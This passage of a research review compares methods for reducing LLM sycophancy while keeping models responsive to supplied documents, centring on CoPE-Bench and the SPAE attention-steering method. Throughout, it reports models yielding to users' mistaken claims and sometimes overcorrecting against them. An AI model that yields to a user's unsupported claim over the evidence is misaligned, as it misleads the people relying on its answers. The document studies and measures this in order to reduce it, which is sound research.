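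The sources in that comparison only named or endorsed an answer. CoPE-Bench, from He and colleagues, adds passages and presents each question in six ways. Three match the lighthouse example, with a wrong claim from the user, an edited passage, or both. The other three are the plain question and two controls, in which either the user or the document supports the answer the model already gives. The controls show whether an intervention damages answers that were already right.

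Half of the 300 test questions come from NQ-Swap, which supplies short passages with the answer swapped for another. The other half come from TruthfulQA, where the "document" is a one-line note that repeats one of the answer options. The researchers tested five models and for each one kept only the questions it answered correctly without added text. For Qwen3.5-9B, that left 182 questions, 55 with passages and 127 with notes. The yielding rate covers all prompts in which the user is wrong, with or without a document. The updating rate covers all prompts with a conflicting document, whether or not the user is also wrong.

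In one CoPE-Bench prompt, the user reports that a professor gave the answer in class. This counts as pressure rather than evidence, whereas Shapira and colleagues treat a professor as a credible source. CoPE-Bench therefore measures whether a model follows supplied text over reported claims, not whether it weighs all claims by their credibility. An archive that wants answers from its own collection needs a model that follows the supplied text.

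### Removing the opinion or amplifying the context

Two existing types of method each improve one rate and worsen the other. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B. He and colleagues calculated selectivity before rounding the rates, so it can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded rates in the table.

| Method | Yielding | Updating | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 50.5% | 26.1 |
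| System 2 Attention | 9.3% | 31.3% | 22.0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 42.6% | 53.8% | 11.3 |
| AutoPASTA | 30.8% | 58.2% | 27.5 |
| SPAE | 6.0% | 60.2% | 54.1 |

In *System 2 Attention* (S2A), the model first rewrites the request to remove irrelevant or biasing material, then answers from the rewritten version. This cut yielding by 15 points but also cut updating by 19. Updating fell most on the real passages, from 67.3% to 28.2%. The rewriting step probably deleted or "corrected" the edited fact along with the opinion, although the published rates don't show which.

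*Context-aware decoding* does the opposite. At each word, the model calculates its scores for possible next words with and without the added text, and the method exaggerates the difference. At the strength He and colleagues used,

adjusted score = 2 × (score with the added text) − (score without it)

If the archive's passage raises the score of 1881 from 2 to 5, the method adjusts it to 8. But the visitor's remark is also added text, so the method exaggerates its effect on 1902 in the same way. When the user was wrong and the prompt contained no document, yielding to the user rose from 26.4% to 48.4%.

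S2A and context-aware decoding are both less selective than the unmodified model. Even so, someone who measured only yielding would choose S2A, and someone who measured only updating would choose context-aware decoding over no change.

### How SPAE separates the claim from the evidence

SPAE (Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence), a method proposed by He and colleagues, runs the same model twice. In the first run, the model reads the whole request and copies out, word for word, any statement of what someone believes the answer is, along with the shortest phrase in the supplied material that answers the question. In the lighthouse example, these would be "I'm fairly sure it was 1902" and "1881". A program then finds both quotations in the original prompt.

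In the second run, the model answers the original prompt while SPAE changes how much attention it pays to each quotation. At every position, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. SPAE first multiplies the weights on the user's claim by α, which is 0.3 for Qwen3.5-9B, and rescales all the weights so that they again add up to 1. If s is the evidence's share of attention at that point, SPAE then raises it to a target

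u = the smaller of s + 0.5 and 0.7

by multiplying the evidence's weights by

λ = u(1 − s) / (s(1 − u))

and rescaling again. If s is already above 0.7, SPAE leaves it alone.

Suppose that, just before the model writes the year, one head gives 40% of its attention to the visitor's claim, 10% to "1881" and 50% to everything else.

| Step | Visitor's claim | "1881" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
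| Before | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| After suppressing the claim | 16.7% | 13.9% | 69.4% |
| After amplifying the evidence | 7.0% | 63.9% | 29.1% |

In the first step, the claim's weight falls to 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12. The weights now add up to 0.72, and dividing each by 0.72 gives the second row. The target for "1881" is then 0.139 + 0.5 = 0.639, which requires a multiplier of about 11. The claim starts with four times as much attention as the evidence and ends with about a ninth as much.

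Only 8 of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-9B use this kind of attention. The other 24 keep a running summary of the text, and a number between 0 and 1 controls how strongly each token changes the summary. In these layers, SPAE multiplies that number by 0.3 for the claim and moves it halfway towards 1 for the evidence. A value of 0.4 would become 0.12 for a token in the visitor's claim and 0.7 for a token in "1881".

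He and colleagues illustrate SPAE by asking when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built in Cleveland. Qwen3.8-27B's memorized answer is 1995, the edited passage gives September 1987, and the user cites a professor who said 2010. The unmodified model answers 2010. With SPAE, it quotes the professor's claim and "September 1987", but not the two other years in the passage, and answers September 1987.

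### What SPAE changed

SPAE more than doubled the selectivity of Qwen3.5-9B. On the other four models, it lowered yielding by 5 to 19 points and raised updating by 6 to 17. This is good evidence that a team can reduce sycophancy without making a model less likely to change its answers in general, at least when the prompt contains one claim and one short text.

The prompts with both a document and a wrong user show where the gain came from:

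| Qwen3.5-9B, joint prompts | Document's answer | User's answer | Memory answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 44.0% | 22.5% | 25.8% | 7.7% |
| S2A | 28.6% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 9.3% |
| SPAE | 58.2% | 5.5% | 25.3% | 11.0% |

SPAE and S2A both cut the share of answers that followed the user by more than half. With SPAE, the share that followed the document rose by 14 points, while with S2A the share that came from the model's memory doubled. Reducing deference to the user can therefore help or harm grounding, depending on the method.

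SPAE barely changed how often the model kept its answer from memory, which remained about a quarter of the time. It works much better on conflicts between the user and the document than on conflicts between the document and the model's memory. When the document conflicted with the model's memory and the user gave no opinion, the share of answers the model updated rose only from 57.1% to 62.1%.

A comparison with AutoPASTA also suggests that most of SPAE's advantage comes from suppression. AutoPASTA is an earlier method that has the model pick out relevant text and then makes selected heads attend to it more, without suppressing the user. Its updating rate is two points below SPAE's, well within the margin of error, but its yielding rate is five times as high.

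To test whether the choice of tokens mattered, the researchers kept SPAE's settings but applied them to the same number of randomly chosen tokens. On Qwen3.5-9B, yielding rose to 30.2%, updating fell to 42.0%, and selectivity fell to 11.8 points, worse than with no intervention. On Gemma-4-26B, random tokens made almost no difference. Replacing the model's quotations with the correct ones from the benchmark's annotations raised Qwen3.5-9B's selectivity from 54.1 to 60.2, so better quoting would help somewhat.

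The quoting step can mistake document text for user pressure, which should worry an archive because SPAE then suppresses that part of the document. When the prompt contained a conflicting document and no user opinion, Qwen3.5-9B made this mistake 7% of the time, compared with 2% when the document agreed with the expected answer. The model may be more likely to treat a statement as mere opinion when it contradicts what the model learned in training, which would bring back some of its tendency to favour that knowledge over the document.

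Quotation also has limits that are hard to see with short test prompts. SPAE suppresses one continuous stretch of text, so if a visitor names 1902 in several separate places, some of those mentions would not be suppressed. Its instructions class "my teacher said X" as pressure, and a visitor's accurate report of what is written on the plaque might be classed the same way. Some requests, such as summarising why the lighthouse opened late, cannot be answered with a short phrase.

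### When the user is right

Setting α = 0, which hides the user's claim from attention entirely, gave the best results when users were wrong. Qwen3.5-9B yielded on only 1.9% of items and followed the document in 68.7% of joint prompts. But when the user endorsed the right answer, its accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.9%, a loss of eight questions. He and colleagues used separate development questions to choose α = 0.3, looking for high selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the two controls. At that setting, accuracy with a correct user was 97.8% on the test questions.

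The drop in accuracy is odd because the model had answered all of these questions correctly without the user's help. Hiding the claim should have returned it to those answers. It nearly did so on the short-answer questions, where 52 of the 55 replies were identical to those the model gave when the researchers deleted the claim. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from the multiple-choice questions, where the model reasons at length before answering and a small disturbance can change the outcome.

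An archive might reasonably accept this loss, since its passages are meant to settle the question, but a tutoring service should be more careful because its users often make useful corrections.

### Steering along a direction

SPAE selects which words in each prompt to act on. Most steering methods instead find one direction in the model's activations and apply it to every prompt, whether or not the prompt contains an opinion or a document.

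*Contrastive activation addition* is the usual method of this kind. He and colleagues derived the sycophantic direction from 1,000 standard pairs of sycophantic and truthful replies and tried 40 combinations of layer and strength. For Qwen3.5-9B, the combination that did best on their development questions added the sycophantic direction rather than subtracting it. On the test questions, yielding rose from 24.5% to 32.1%, and updating stayed at about 50%. The method worked better on Qwen2.5-14B, where yielding fell from 21.9% to 16.3% and updating rose from 40.8% to 42.3%.

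*Head-probe steering*, the method Genadi and colleagues used on heads that respond to a user's doubt, also had little effect here. He and colleagues tested it in conversations where the model answered first and received the claim, the document or both in the next message. For Qwen3.5-9B, yielding fell from 46.2% to 41.0% and updating fell from 55.2% to 52.3%, partly because the model became less likely to change its answer in general.

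Ma and colleagues tried to correct for the similarity between the yielding and updating directions. They removed from each direction the part that points along the other:

adjusted yielding direction = v − (v · w / w · w) w

where v is the original yielding direction and w is the updating direction. If both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, this subtracts 0.6w from v and leaves a direction of length 0.8 at right angles to w. Steering along it doesn't move the activation along the updating direction at that point. Later layers can still combine the two, so the behaviour itself has no such protection.

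They tested this orthogonalized steering on TruthfulQA in 36 settings that combined four models, three places to intervene and three objectives. A setting counted as selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved both for a reference note and for the same note presented as the user's belief. The number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 overall, increasing in three models but falling from 2 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B.

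These counts are weak evidence because the criterion counts changes of any size. Qwen3-8B's only selective setting left yielding unchanged and raised each updating rate by 1.3 points, or about one question. Llama-3.1's best result is larger, with yielding down 9.4 points and updating for the note up 4.5 points, but these changes are still only about five and three questions, respectively. Ma and colleagues present the method as a preliminary exploration.

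He and colleagues built their own version from the published description. In Qwen3.5-9B, it raised yielding from 46.2% to 48.8% and updating from 55.2% to 62.1%. In Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered yielding from 45.6% to 32.2% and updating from 51.0% to 38.9%. Selectivity rose by only four points in the first model and one in the second.

The questions used to tune a method can matter as much as the method. When He and colleagues chose AutoPASTA's attention heads using only prompts in which the user was wrong, the model's rate of yielding to the user on such prompts fell from 26.4% to 10.4%. But when a document was present, the share of answers that followed the user rose from 22.5% to 33.0%, and accuracy with a document that agreed with the model fell from 94.0% to 83.0%. A team that tunes its intervention only on prompts without documents could easily make its assistant worse when documents are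 supplied.

### Telling the model how to treat documents

The conversation tests also included system prompts, and their wording made a large difference. One prompt, from an earlier benchmark, describes Andrew, an independent thinker who relies on evidence rather than social pressure, and asks the model to answer as Andrew would. The *task-aware* prompt, written by He and colleagues, tells the model to answer from any supplied passage or note, and adds that if the request only reports someone's belief, "that belief is not evidence, so answer from your own knowledge."

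Each cell gives the share of items on which the model adopted the conflicting document's answer, first with only the document and then with both the document and a mistaken user.

| Model | No change | Andrew prompt | Task-aware prompt | SPAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81% / 43% | 78% / 40% | 85% / 51% | 82% / 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% / 30% | 72% / 30% | 86% / 53% | 77% / 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67% / 35% | 63% / 31% | 76% / 45% | 69% / 50% |
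| Gemma-4-26B | 79% / 39% | 62% / 37% | 83% / 47% | 75% / 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86% / 31% | 67% / 24% | 89% / 61% | 80% / 75% |

The Andrew prompt reduced yielding in all five models, for example from 21.0% to 3.0% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also made every model less likely to follow a document when no user had objected. In the joint prompts, Qwen3.8-27B's memory answers rose from 41% to 68%. Its selectivity still improved from 37 to 43 points because yielding fell by more than updating did, so selectivity alone would not have revealed that the model followed documents less.

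In all five models, the task-aware prompt reduced yielding less than the Andrew prompt did, but it increased the use of documents with or without a dispute. It states almost the same rule that the benchmark uses for scoring, which gave it an advantage over a general instruction. Developers can have the same advantage, however, when they know which material the assistant should follow, as the staff of an archive would.

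SPAE was best in disputes but not otherwise. With the document alone, three of the five models followed it less often under SPAE than with no change at all, and all five followed it less often than with the task-aware prompt. Which method suits an archive therefore depends on how often visitors state an opinion. Suppose the passage contradicts Qwen3.8-27B's memory on 100 questions, and a visitor asserts a wrong answer on ten of them. The expected number of answers that follow the passage is

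- no change: 90 × 0.855 + 10 × 0.312 ≈ 80
- Andrew prompt: 90 × 0.672 + 10 × 0.242 ≈ 63
- task-aware prompt: 90 × 0.892 + 10 × 0.613 ≈ 86
- SPAE: 90 × 0.801 + 10 × 0.753 ≈ 80

On these figures, SPAE would outperform the task-aware prompt only if visitors asserted a wrong answer in about 40% of the conflicts. The comparison is rough because it treats notes and passages alike and assumes all wrong claims are equally persuasive. He and colleagues did not test SPAE and the prompt together, which would be an obvious next step for a team that can alter its model's attention.

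### Turning claims into questions

Other researchers have changed the user's message or asked the model to imagine a different one. *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared yes-or-no questions with statements of the same content. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy in response to the questions. Responses to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' sycophancy scale, and scores rose as the user sounded more certain.

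The researchers then had a model convert each statement into a question before answering. This worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, especially when a separate model did the rewriting. UK AISI did not report testing whether the models still used evidence or documents. Its prompts were about hobbies, relationships, and mental and physical health, and had no clear factual answer.

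The method might help less with factual questions. Rewriting "I'm fairly sure it was 1902" as "Did the lighthouse open in 1902?" removes the visitor's confidence but still names 1902. According to *Not One Belief*, the named answer accounts for most of a user's influence on short factual questions. The supplied passage stays intact if the model rewrites only the visitor's message. But if it rewrites the whole prompt, "The lighthouse opened in 1881" could also become a question, and the assistant might lose evidence as it did with S2A.

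Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, used a more elaborate prompt and did test evidence, though only briefly. They measured sycophancy on contested yes-or-no questions with

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" when the user leans towards yes / share of "yes" when the user leans towards no)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A model that says yes 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second scores log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6. A model that ignores the user's leaning scores 0.

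A plain instruction not to be sycophantic reduced the score in some of the six models but raised it in Llama 4 Scout. A *counterfactual* prompt with ten worked examples brought most scores close to zero. In each example, the model notes what the user suggests, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reasons from general knowledge, and then decides. When the user's opinion was worded confidently, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.06, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.37, which means it said yes less than half as often when the user leaned towards yes as when the user leaned towards no.

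The examples may have encouraged this overcorrection. In all ten, the model's first reaction contradicts the user, although its final answer agrees with the user in five.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested whether Claude Sonnet still responded to evidence by having it write an argument for and against each of 100 debate questions. Under the counterfactual prompt, these arguments still moved its answers in the expected direction, so the model was not ignoring everything it was told. But they describe the test only under that prompt, so it doesn't show whether the prompt weakened the influence of evidence. The test also covers only one model and questions without a settled answer, which is very different from replacing a remembered date with one from a passage.

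### Small tests and false documents

The results for SPAE and the task-aware prompt are the most relevant to a document assistant, but they come from a small test. Qwen3.5-9B's rate of yielding fell from 24.5% to 6.0%, which is much too large a drop to be chance with 182 questions per condition. The evidence on real passages is weaker, since updating on them rose from 67.3% to 74.5%, or eight more of 110 prompts. The passages are also very short, and each prompt contains only one. An archive's search might return ten pages that partly disagree, and the first step of SPAE would have to choose among them.

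A more basic objection is that a method could do well on CoPE-Bench by making a model more gullible, because every conflicting document in the benchmark is false and a model that keeps the true answer is scored as stubborn. If someone planted a forged page in the archive's collection, SPAE would direct more attention to the forged date, since it does not check whether a document is credible.

The rule is defensible for the passages, because the single-turn prompts tell the model to answer using the passage, and the model cannot distinguish a falsified date from a revised one. The rule is harder to defend for the notes. The single-turn prompts do not tell the model to use them, and a note may only assert a common misconception after the word "Background". Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, and by that standard a model has little reason to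 abandon a well-founded answer for an unexplained note. Some of what the benchmark scores as stubbornness on the notes is arguably good judgment. Before any intervention, Qwen3.5-9B followed the notes 43.3% of the time and the passages 67.3%, which fits this reading, although the two sets also differ in their questions and answer format.

The comparison between methods holds despite the objection, because SPAE improved both rates on the passages as well as on the notes. The objection does mean that a higher updating rate isn't always an improvement. Ma et al. avoid rewarding gullibility by using only true evidence, but neither test mixes reliable and unreliable documents. He et al. list uncertain reliability as an open problem and suggest that future versions adjust the amplification to the source's credibility.

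An archive could build such a test from its own collection. Some passages would give a revised date from a current catalogue, and others would give the same date from a page marked as withdrawn. A good assistant would follow the current catalogue but not rely on the withdrawn page, and it would not defer to the visitor's unsupported claim in either case.
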